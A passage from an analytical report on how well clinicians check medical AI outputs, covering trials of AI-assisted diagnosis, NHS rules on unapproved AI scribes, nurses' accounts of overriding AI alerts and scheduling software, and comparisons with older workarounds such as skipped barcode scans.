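Clinicians also make the opposite mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients, sometimes showing them an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

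The radiologists' average accuracy improved when they saw the clinical history, which the AI lacked, but not when they saw the AI's predictions. Their estimates moved towards the predictions, so they had not ignored the AI. The predictions helped when the AI was highly confident or the radiologist was unsure, but did harm when the AI was uncertain or the radiologist was confident.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both were based on the same image. In their model, the second mistake can make a radiologist less accurate, but the first alone cannot, because good evidence still helps when it is given too little weight.

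In a hypothetical case, a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and then notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. The odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI flags pneumonia because of the same shadow, so its flag adds no new information and the probability should stay at 50%. If the radiologist treats the flag as new evidence but discounts it, letting it double the odds instead of quadrupling them, the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%, which is still too confident.

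*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) combines a new experiment with a re-analysis of the radiologists' data, and again finds that people give AI too little weight. The classifier dates from 2019, and radiologists might trust a current system more. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI alone, which is one argument for relying less on the clinician's check.

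### AI alone compared with doctors who use it

If doctors accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, a doctor with AI should do better than the doctor or the AI alone. Trials with language models have mostly not found this.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first such experiments, using GPT-4, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to the model and 74% for those with conventional resources such as internet searches, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

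Doctors may not have known how to use the software. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's and pointed out where they disagreed. In a trial with 70 doctors in December 2024 and January 2025, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. Doctors without AI scored 75%. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract, but neither AI-assisted group's score differed significantly from the AI's. Better design therefore seems to have brought doctors' scores much closer to the AI's, but not above it.

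Everett and colleagues also found signs in the transcripts that the doctor's answers influenced the model's analysis, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case before considering those answers. If a doctor shares a diagnosis before asking the AI for a second opinion, that opinion may partly repeat the doctor's own.

The gap persisted with a newer model. An expanded version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study from April 2026 with 101 American generalist doctors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The doctors wrote plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. They did better when they could use AI, but still scored below leading models working alone. Doctors who used the assistant exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case, and many left out appropriate suggestions it had given them. Their plans would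 have scored higher if they had added all of the assistant's recommendations, good or bad. These combined plans would also have outscored the assistant, evidently because the doctors had thought of useful things that it had missed.

Part of this apparent under-reliance may come from how researchers mark the answers. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) points out that a model can list every textbook test without constraint, while doctors spread tests over several visits and ration those unlikely to help. A marking scheme that penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests will favour the model. Wu and colleagues did penalise inappropriate recommendations, but their experts rated only medical harm to the patient and ignored financial cost. Their automated marker also often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating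 it. Doctors who left out a suggestion may sometimes have been right that the patient didn't need it.

The smaller *Scalable Evaluation* study gives a more favourable picture of doctors' judgement. Nine primary care doctors who reviewed AI recommendations used them selectively, relied on them most for cases outside their own field, and made very few harmful changes to their plans.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

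The same people both over-rely and under-rely on AI. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with passages from its sources, and could revise their own answers. The assistant, CORA, ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model whose weights anyone can download. The researchers chose it partly because a clinic could run it on its own computers.

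Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The most informative decisions about oversight are the 219 in which only the doctor or only CORA was initially right.

| Who was right at first | Decisions | Doctor rejected CORA's answer | Doctor accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 48 | 31 (64.6%), correctly | 17, wrongly |
| CORA | 171 | 61 (35.7%), wrongly | 110, correctly |

The doctors were more likely to reject a wrong answer than a correct one, so they exercised some judgement. But they accepted about a third of the wrong answers and rejected about a third of the correct ones. Because CORA was usually right, 61 of the 92 rejections were mistakes.

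Doctors cannot see directly whether an AI output is correct, so they have to judge it by signs such as their own confidence and how well the advice fits the patient. They will reject good advice when they are confident but wrong, and may accept bad advice when they are right but hesitant. General scepticism would lead them to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI helped individual junior specialists correct between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initial errors, but they also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

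A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of good oversight. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with an image classifier in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted its recommendation in 395 of these, and 95.9% of the resulting diagnoses were correct. When they rejected it, in the other 104, only 31.7% of their diagnoses were correct. Professors of otology rejected 34% of the recommendations they disagreed with, compared with 16% for senior trainees. A hospital that ranked its staff by override rate would have placed the professors well above the trainees, even though the professors' diagnoses were correct in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the recommendation.

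Reviewers of drug alerts, by contrast, often found that most overrides were justified because so many of the alerts were irrelevant. Whether overriding is usually right depends on both the tool's accuracy and the clinician's skill.

### Explanations, warnings and training

Developers often add explanations so that clinicians can check the AI's output. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

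Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, although GPT-4 alone did better than every group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors, but the rejection rates only partly support this. Each range in the table covers both outputs with accurate explanations and outputs with inaccurate ones. For the list, rejection means not choosing its first diagnosis.

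| What radiologists saw | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Correct diagnoses rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| List of five diagnoses | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 6–9% |

Step-by-step reasoning was much better than the list, but radiologists rejected wrong diagnoses about as often with almost no explanation as with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning mainly made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it had to reason step by step (80% of cases against 75%). The formats produced errors in different cases, so some formats' errors may have been easier to spot. In cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

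Citations had a more worrying effect in the dermatology study. When doctors were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues had highlighted the relevant sentences and asked the doctors to rate each source before deciding, so they had probably looked at the evidence more closely than a busy clinician would. Under the FDA's criterion for lighter regulation, professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation. These doctors did review it, and they often accepted a wrong answer because they thought a source supported it.

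Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so doctors who were already inclined to change their minds may have rated the sources more generously. But other experiments had similar results. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong outputs.

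The evidence on training and warnings is weaker. Doctors in the Pakistan trial were still susceptible to errors after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Everett and colleagues reminded all their participants that the AI could make mistakes, so their trial can't show what effect the reminder had.

Experience alone may not correct the problem either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had doctors treat fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The drug worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors struggled to learn that the classification was wrong, even though they saw the result after each treatment. In practice, feedback is usually slower and less clear, because patients differ and recover or deteriorate for many reasons.

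### What experiments leave out

Experiments rarely reproduce the conditions in which clinicians check AI at work. The dermatology study took 20 to 30 minutes and Everett and colleagues' sessions lasted an hour, so neither can show how well doctors check advice at the end of a long shift. Emergency doctors at Rambam opened their AI tool less often at that point. Participants in Everett and colleagues' trial also spent more than ten minutes on each case. A doctor clearing a queue of drafted messages between appointments has far less time for each one, and colleagues or patients may interrupt.

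In a clinic, liability could make accepting a warning feel safer than overriding it, as in the thyroid case, but it could also make doctors read more carefully. The trials can't show which effect is stronger, because mistakes in an experiment have no legal consequences.

Written cases also leave out the patient. With a real patient, a doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis can ask another question, repeat an examination or wait a day, and would catch some errors that a reader would miss. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to practice because the AI made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient.

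Most experiments also put the AI's output in front of the participant, so they don't test the first step of oversight, which is choosing to look at the output. In Wu and colleagues' study, where doctors could choose whether to use the assistant, only 72 of 101 exchanged messages with it, even though they knew that researchers were studying its use.

Trials with real patients can include that choice, but they make it harder to tell what the clinician did with the output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not, and found no detectable difference. The researchers took this as evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments, but the notes would also have looked the same if doctors had paid little attention to the chatbot.

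## Surveys and staff accounts of refusal and unapproved AI use

Employers do not always know which AI tools their clinicians use, unlike researchers who run trials or analyse logs. In June 2025 NHS England, which runs England's health service, warned that clinicians were widely using AI scribes that did not meet its standards.

### The NHS warnings about AI scribes

An official "Priority Notification" dated 9 June 2025 told NHS organisations not to use any AI scribe that failed to meet its requirements. Pharmacy Business' *NHS warns doctors against use of unapproved AI software* noted that the NHS had urged doctors to use scribes to free up time only two months earlier. *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), advice from Essex LMC, a committee that represents local GPs, sets out the notice's requirements. Practices had to assess the risks to patients and their data before using a scribe.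 Any scribe that summarised consultations also had to be at least a Class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk class, for which suppliers certify their own products.

Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, told NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with non-compliant suppliers, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*. Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals* quotes him as writing that non-compliant AI scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice". Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools* reported that some were free trials. A free trial needs no purchase order, so a doctor can start one without IT or safety staff knowing.

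Complying was much harder, and a GP who wanted a scribe that summer could have started using a free one long before finishing the paperwork. Essex LMC noted that a practice's access to apparently compliant suppliers depended on its record system, because NHS digital teams were slow to approve some suppliers' connections. Each scribe also needed a trained clinical safety officer to oversee its introduction. SSLMCs, another local committee organisation, said it was unrealistic for every practice to appoint one, since places on the £475 advanced course were limited. It added that many of the regional NHS boards that practices were supposed to consult could not yet give consistent advice.

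On 15 January 2026 NHS England published a registry of 19 suppliers and again encouraged clinicians to use AI scribes, which it thought could save two or three minutes per consultation (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*). Price-Forbes had described the registry as a "tactical response" to the way the NHS was already using the technology (Digital Health, *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*). The list has since grown to 30, but suppliers certify themselves, and local organisations are responsible for all assurance (NHS England, *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*).

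The standard changed in July 2026, when the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, confirmed that some scribes are not medical devices. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter signed jointly with the MHRA, explains that this covers some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes "for review by a clinician". Scribes intended to support diagnosis or treatment are still devices. A practice could therefore have broken the 2025 rules by using a scribe that lacked a status the MHRA later decided it did not need, so lack of approval is a poor guide to a scribe's accuracy. As with the FDA's exemption, the lighter regulation assumes that a clinician reviews the output, but the regulator does not observe whether this happens.

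The phrase "widely used" doesn't measure unapproved use, and neither does the total number of users. About 40% of UK GPs now use an ambient scribe, according to a BMJ review cited in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026), but that figure includes doctors whose practices chose and assessed the software. A survey could ask about unapproved tools specifically, but respondents would have to know what their employer had approved, under rules that changed within 14 months, and admit to something for which they might be personally liable. The Pulse survey on smartcard-sharing had the same difficulty. An anonymous questionnaire would encourage candour but would still miss doctors who wrongly believe that their scribe is approved.

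### What the employer cannot check

Suppose a GP on a free trial of an AI scribe notices that it has recorded a dose as 50 mg when the patient said 15, and corrects the note. Clinician oversight has worked for that patient. But a colleague may be using the same scribe and miss the same kind of mistake, and the practice has no list of known hazards where the first GP could record it. If the first GP had missed the error too, anyone who found it later would see a note signed by a doctor and would probably blame the doctor's typing.

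NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* is for organisations and does not cover individuals who use tools outside their employer's supervision. It lists staff bypassing the approval process as a risk. The table compares what the guidance expects of an organisation with what is likely when a clinician adopts a scribe on their own.

| What the employer needs to know | Scribe introduced under the guidance | Scribe a clinician adopts alone |
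|---|---|---|
| Who uses it, and how often | The organisation monitors use | The clinician and the supplier know |
| What could go wrong | A safety officer oversees a safety case and hazard log | Nobody has assessed it for that workplace |
| Who checks the output | Trained users review and approve it | The clinician decides whether to check |
| Whether the text reaches the right record | The scribe connects to the record system | The clinician may paste it into the wrong patient's notes |
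| Which errors recur | The organisation audits notes and collects error reports | Colleagues may not know that software wrote the note |

A practice can approve a scribe and still do little of what the middle column describes, especially if it can't find a safety officer. Approval also doesn't ensure that clinicians read the notes. In the Healthcare Today article, GP Tim Cooper argues that the main safety control is a clinician reading carefully and that "almost nobody has been trained to do it". Cooper is a clinical director at Heidi, which sells scribes and sponsored the article. He acknowledges the conflict of interest, and his claim hardly promotes Heidi's product, but he gives no figures on how many clinicians have been trained.

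Even with approved scribes, NHS England wants organisations normally to delete the audio and transcript once they have a verified summary, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026). Deletion protects patients' privacy but destroys the best evidence of whether the clinician verified the summary properly. Organisations may keep recordings for a clear reason, such as monitoring the tool's performance, so an employer could retain a sample and check it. But an employer has no say over recordings from a scribe it doesn't know about. Essex LMC advises practices to ask suppliers how long they keep recordings of patients' voices and whether they train AI on them, but a doctor who has signed up for a trial alone may never have asked.

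The 2025 notice also stated that liability for a non-compliant scribe would fall on the trust, the practice or the individual clinician. That may deter some doctors from using one, but it also gives those who already do a reason to keep quiet about the source of any serious error they find.

### Nurses' accounts of overriding AI

English doctors adopted AI scribes because they wanted them, but many American nurses say that employers choose the tools and that nurses have little power to reject the output.

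In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, 40% of those whose workplaces used software to predict patients' outcomes, complications or discharge needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Advisory Board (2024) also reports that 60% of nurses did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The 40% figure does not show that nurses had to follow the scores, because a nurse who can't edit a score may still be free to disregard it and write down why. Hospitals also have a good reason to stop staff overwriting scores, since doing so would make it impossible to tell how well the software was predicting.

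National Nurses United published the survey with a press release calling for "an immediate pause on implementing A.I. in health care settings." The union is more hostile to AI than most American unions, many of which want a say in how employers introduce the technology but do not reject it, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*.

Members of the same union supplied the evidence for *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that has long criticised the AI industry. The report opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, whose shift combines real nurses' experiences. She has spent a week looking for someone who can override the scheduling software that gave her a shift she had asked not to work. During the night she checks AI-generated summaries and orders for errors and suggests corrections.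 Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake.

Susan's night is a composite of problems nurses raised, so it doesn't show how many of them any one nurse had. The researchers held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states, and a workshop with about 60 nurses. 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news summary, reports that all were members of National Nurses United and that the researchers accept their sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital. AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* calls the research "independent, participatory, and action-oriented", and Wells and Park want people to judge AI by how it shifts power and changes care as well as by technical benchmarks.

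Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* includes a more detailed account from a nurse, Adam Hart. He was helping in a Nevada emergency department when the hospital's AI system flagged a newly arrived woman for sepsis. Her blood pressure was dangerously low, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. He objected, the charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

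Hart objected to the treatment, though the alert may well have been right that the woman had sepsis. The software was advisory, but the protocol and the charge nurse had turned its warning into an order, so Hart could stop the treatment only by defying a colleague. He did so as an established nurse at the hospital, with a doctor within earshot. A newer nurse might have started the fluids. This is Hart's own account. The hospital would not discuss the case, but said that AI supports the judgement of its staff and does not supersede it.

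Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, and he objects that this takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. If his estimate is right, the alerts have a positive predictive value of about 50%, far above the 12% to 26% of the Epic sepsis models, perhaps because the central team has already filtered out the worst alerts. An accuracy that looks good in a validation study can still feel intolerable to a nurse who has to leave a sick patient for each false alarm. Kaiser told the magazine that care teams make the decisions and that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously.

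Kaiser's telephone advice nurses describe more direct pressure. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports their complaint that AI and workplace monitoring put speed and savings ahead of safety. In KVIA's republished version, *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticised those who spent more than 15 minutes on a call. Such criticism could discourage nurses from questioning a machine's output when doing so would lengthen the call, even if no rule forbids it.

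Hospitals sometimes drop a tool that nurses object to. In 2023 UC Davis Health began trying the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, on its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative on the unit, told Scientific American that its alerts were vague and often led nowhere. She had used the union contract to request a formal discussion before the launch, and felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. English managers had seen the GPs who avoided Choose and Book in much the same way. After about a year the hospital dropped the device because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring, which supports the nurses' complaint.

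Accounts collected by unions and journalists over-represent nurses who have complaints. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, based on a survey of more than 500 US nurses, found that nurses believed strongly in AI's potential but made limited use of it, although nearly 65% were using more AI tools than a year earlier. McKinsey advises health care organisations on changes of this kind, so it has an interest in the findings. *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) reports that Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, worries that tools built without nurses will add to their work but is enthusiastic about software that spots sepsis from small changes over several hours. None of these sources reports the share of nurses who have wanted to override an AI output and felt unable to.

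### The dispute over HCA's scheduling software

Susan's scheduling problem comes from complaints about a real staffing tool, Timpani, developed by HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company. Timpani does not diagnose patients, so a manager who checks its schedules is not exercising clinician oversight in the sense used here. The dispute is still relevant because it concerns whether a human review works, and because the schedule determines how many nurses are on hand to check everything else.

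HCA launched Timpani at nine hospitals in 2023 and now uses it in more than 130, according to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026). Nurses in the AI Now study said that it had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. A different union, 1199SEIU, made similar complaints in June during contract talks with 19 HCA hospitals in Florida. Its *Workers Address Affordability Crisis & AI Overreach To Kick Off Contract Negotiations* (2026) alleges that the system denies paid leave and ignores preferences. Complaints from two unions with separate memberships are better evidence than complaints from one, though both unions are in dispute with the company.

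HCA says that nursing leaders decide the schedules. According to a profile of an HCA executive published by the software company MEDITECH, a nurse leader reviews each final schedule "to ensure human oversight", and the first hospitals to use the software honoured 98% of requests not to work a shift. HCA responded to the AI Now report by arguing that the opinions of 16 union members can't measure the software's performance, and that the software has saved nurse managers a great deal of time.

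Much of what the nurses and HCA say can be true at once. If the nurses at one hospital made 1,000 such requests in a month, a 98% success rate would still leave 20 refused, enough to anger many nurses. The 98% figure comes from the early hospitals and does not cover runs of consecutive shifts or understaffed units. HCA is right that 16 people can't establish how often the software fails, but they can establish what schedules particular nurses worked, and HCA's reply does not address those schedules.

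Even if a nurse leader reviews every schedule, a nurse who wants a change may not get help. Susan could not find anyone who could override the software, and a leader who approves the whole month at once might not notice her request among hundreds. Managers may have saved time because the schedules were good or because they stopped examining them closely. HCA could settle this by publishing how many schedules its nurse leaders changed and how many of the remaining problems they had missed.

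### Why silent non-use rarely produces an incident report

Hospitals rely on staff to report incidents such as falls and wrong doses. A report will mention AI only if someone notices that something went wrong, connects it with the software, and is willing to write it down.

Silent non-use usually goes unreported because nothing visible happens. In the first Michigan test of the Epic Sepsis Model, about five in every 1,000 hospital stays involved a patient with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. Those are the stays in which ignoring an alert could most plausibly have harmed the patient. But ward staff would see only sepsis that was treated late, which already happened fairly often before AI. A nurse filling in an incident form would have no reason to mention a score that nobody had opened. To find such cases, an investigator would have to start with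 the patients who deteriorated and check the log for what the software had displayed and to whom.

Approving a note without reading it leaves more evidence, because the wrong dose or invented symptom is in the record. The error may stay there for months until another clinician relies on it. By then the organisation has probably deleted the recording, and the error looks like any other mistake in a doctor's notes. The clinician who signed the note is best placed to explain the error, but would have to report their own failure to read it and, if the AI scribe was unapproved, their use of that too.

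Successful overrides can also easily go unrecorded. Hart's patient avoided the fluids, so there was no injury to investigate, and the public knows about the case because Hart described it to a journalist. A hospital that hears only about harm will miss many of the cases in which a nurse caught a software error, just as managers did not learn about the missing drugs and broken scanners that nurses dealt with on the spot.

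In a July 2026 letter, NHS England and the MHRA told boards to ensure that incident reporting arrangements are "clear and understood" and to monitor risks continuously. NHS England's guidance adds that organisations should collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. They will need this data because the number of incident reports is hard to interpret alone. If a trust has received no reports about its AI scribe, the scribe may be accurate, or doctors may not be reading the notes closely enough to notice errors.

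## How far the evidence from older systems applies to AI oversight

GPs avoided the national booking system, nurses skipped barcode scans and doctors overrode most drug alerts. This record suggests an argument that clinicians will not reliably check AI:

1. Clinicians often bypass a task that someone else imposes on them if it costs time and does not help the patient in front of them.
2. Checking AI output is often such a task.
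3. Clinicians assigned to check AI output will therefore often not do it.

Legal scholars have reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that clinicians are poorly prepared to oversee AI, mostly because they lack the expertise or the time. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a trap in which policymakers respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person to the decision. These scholars are mainly concerned with whether clinicians can oversee AI. The argument from older systems adds that clinicians who are able to do so may still skip a check that seems pointless.

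### Whether clinicians bypass such tasks

Good evidence supports the first premise as a tendency. Dutch nurses deviated from the barcode procedure in most of the medication administrations observed, and more often when they had more patients. The national programme's X-ray storage succeeded even though it was imposed, so imposition alone does not explain such behaviour.

The two-nurse check that hospitals require for some drugs is a similar burden, although it involves no software. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that nurses did the check for between about half and nearly all administrations, depending on the setting. They were less likely to do it when they were busy or interrupted, could not find a second nurse, or thought the risk was low. A hospital can therefore get staff to carry out a burdensome check almost every time. But researchers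 often counted a documented second check without establishing whether the second nurse had worked independently, so high compliance does not guarantee careful checking.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports that the two-nurse sign-off was "performative at best" on the children's wards it describes. One nurse said of a dose that had not changed in three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and saw no reason to repeat the whole process.

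Almost every check seems useless to the person doing it, and that impression is usually correct, because a check changes a patient's care only when something is wrong. The more accurate an AI tool is, the stronger the impression will be.

### Whether checking AI is such a task

Many clinicians use AI by choice, which counts against the second premise. Use of AI by US physicians rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, according to American Medical Association figures in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, and English GPs took up unapproved scribes. But a doctor who chooses a scribe wants the draft, and has to review it as a result. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on scribes, this review involves learning how the product fails, comparing the note with memory or a transcript, correcting omissions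 and deciding which errors matter. Clinicians are expected to confirm that the note is accurate, but the guidance does not define the working conditions in which they could reasonably do so.

Whether checking adds time depends on what it is compared with. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* compares clinicians who used at least a tenth of an AI draft with those who started from a blank reply. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* covers notes for 68 patients at an orthopaedic clinic.

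| Task | With an AI draft | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patient message: reading before acting (median) | 53 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Patient message: writing (median) | 74 seconds | 88 seconds |
| Patient message: total (median) | 153 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Orthopaedic note: editing or writing (mean) | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |

Clinicians spent the time they saved writing messages on extra reading. The evidence on notes looks more favourable. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that included review and editing, and found that AI significantly reduced documentation time. The results varied widely between studies and showed a statistical pattern that can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

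A clinician who compares using AI with working without it may therefore not find checking a burden. Once the draft is on the screen, however, the clinician can either read it before signing or sign it unread. Based on the orthopaedic clinic's averages, a doctor with 20 patients would save about nine minutes by using the AI and editing every note, and 27 minutes by signing them all unread.

Advisory AI usually doesn't save clinicians any writing, so all the time they spend evaluating its advice is extra work. In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) had NHS clinicians hold simulated consultations with actors and a mock AI tool. A recommendation surprised one diabetes doctor, who said that in real life they would have taken extra time to go through the guidelines.

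Employers may also fill the time that AI saves with more work. Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, describe a clinician whose new employer offered AI tools and required the clinician to see at least 21 patients a day. They suggest clinicians have a limited "verification budget", the mental effort they are willing to put into checking a machine's work. Their evidence is 39 comments from five Reddit discussions, which can show that this happens to some people but not how often.

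The second premise is weakest on whether checking helps the patient. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians in California who used an AI scribe. One draft had given a patient their spouse's transplant history, and correcting that plainly helps the patient. But clinicians also read and edited the drafts to protect themselves from lawsuits and to justify their bills, and a doctor who reads for billing details may not notice that a symptom is missing. Most of the 30 were heavy users, and all had agreed to be interviewed, so clinicians outside the study may be less careful.

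The premise therefore fits unrequested risk scores and alerts better than it does notes and messages. Clinicians have good reasons to check notes, but they can also easily avoid doing so.

### Whether the checks go undone

Doctors checked machine interpretations long before current AI. Most modern ECG machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, print a suggested diagnosis for the doctor to confirm or correct. Lindow, Kron and colleagues examined six months of recordings from every primary care centre in one Swedish region (*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, 2019). The software reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two heart rhythm disorders, in 988 patients, and experts who re-read the recordings judged 89 of the reports wrong.

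The doctor's interpretation was on file for 77 of the 89 cases. Of these, doctors corrected the software's error in 41 and accepted it in 36 (47%). Twelve patients started blood thinners they did not need, though none had a major bleed. In nine cases the doctor consulted a cardiologist, and all of those patients got the right diagnosis.

The assigned check failed almost half the time, though not necessarily because doctors skipped it. Doctors may have looked carefully and still accepted some of the 36 errors. In a trial described by Lindow and colleagues, hospital doctors in training read 57% of a set of ECGs correctly without the computer's help and 48% when the computer gave a wrong diagnosis. Two earlier hospital studies found that doctors corrected 76% and 85% of the software's errors. Primary care doctors need a much broader range of knowledge and have less practice with ECGs, which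 could explain much of the gap between them and hospital doctors.

Early evidence on AI scribes also suggests that doctors do not simply sign the drafts they are given. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with 31 volunteer doctors in California. Doctors left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unedited. In a separate sample of 356 drafts that the doctors rated, they had no concerns about 68%. If the two samples are comparable, the doctors edited many drafts with nothing seriously wrong, so they must at least have opened them.

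That still doesn't show that the doctors verified the notes. In the rated sample, 19 drafts (5.3%) had errors that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected, so a doctor would see one in about every 19 notes. The average share of words that individual doctors changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Taylor and colleagues did not report how many serious errors remained in the signed notes.

*For the record*, a review of voice technology, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

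Some clinicians will skip the check, especially when they are busy, but many will do part of it, or do it and miss the error. The conclusion that clinicians will often not do the check is therefore too simple. The older evidence on workarounds mainly concerns skipped checks. Even if an employer eliminated those, some doctors would still read the ECG and agree with the wrong diagnosis.

### What differs between the older systems and AI

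In AI oversight the clinician checks the software, which reverses the roles in barcode scanning. A nurse who skips the scan still knows something about the patient and the drug, and may notice a mistake without the computer. If a doctor signs an AI-written note without reading it, nobody has checked it. Scanning also needs little judgement, since the codes either match or they don't. A clinician can complete every step of reviewing an AI output and still reach the wrong answer, so barcode compliance rates are a poor guide to how well clinicians would detect AI errors. The two-nurse check and the ECG are closer comparisons because both require someone to judge work that is already done.

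Staff often avoided the national programme's slow, centrally chosen record systems. By contrast, doctors are likely to keep using a popular AI scribe but neglect to check its notes. Health systems that rely on the programme's history may therefore overestimate how often staff will refuse to use AI and underestimate how often they will approve its output without reading it. That history is a better guide to tools that employers impose, such as the risk scores that American nurses complain about.

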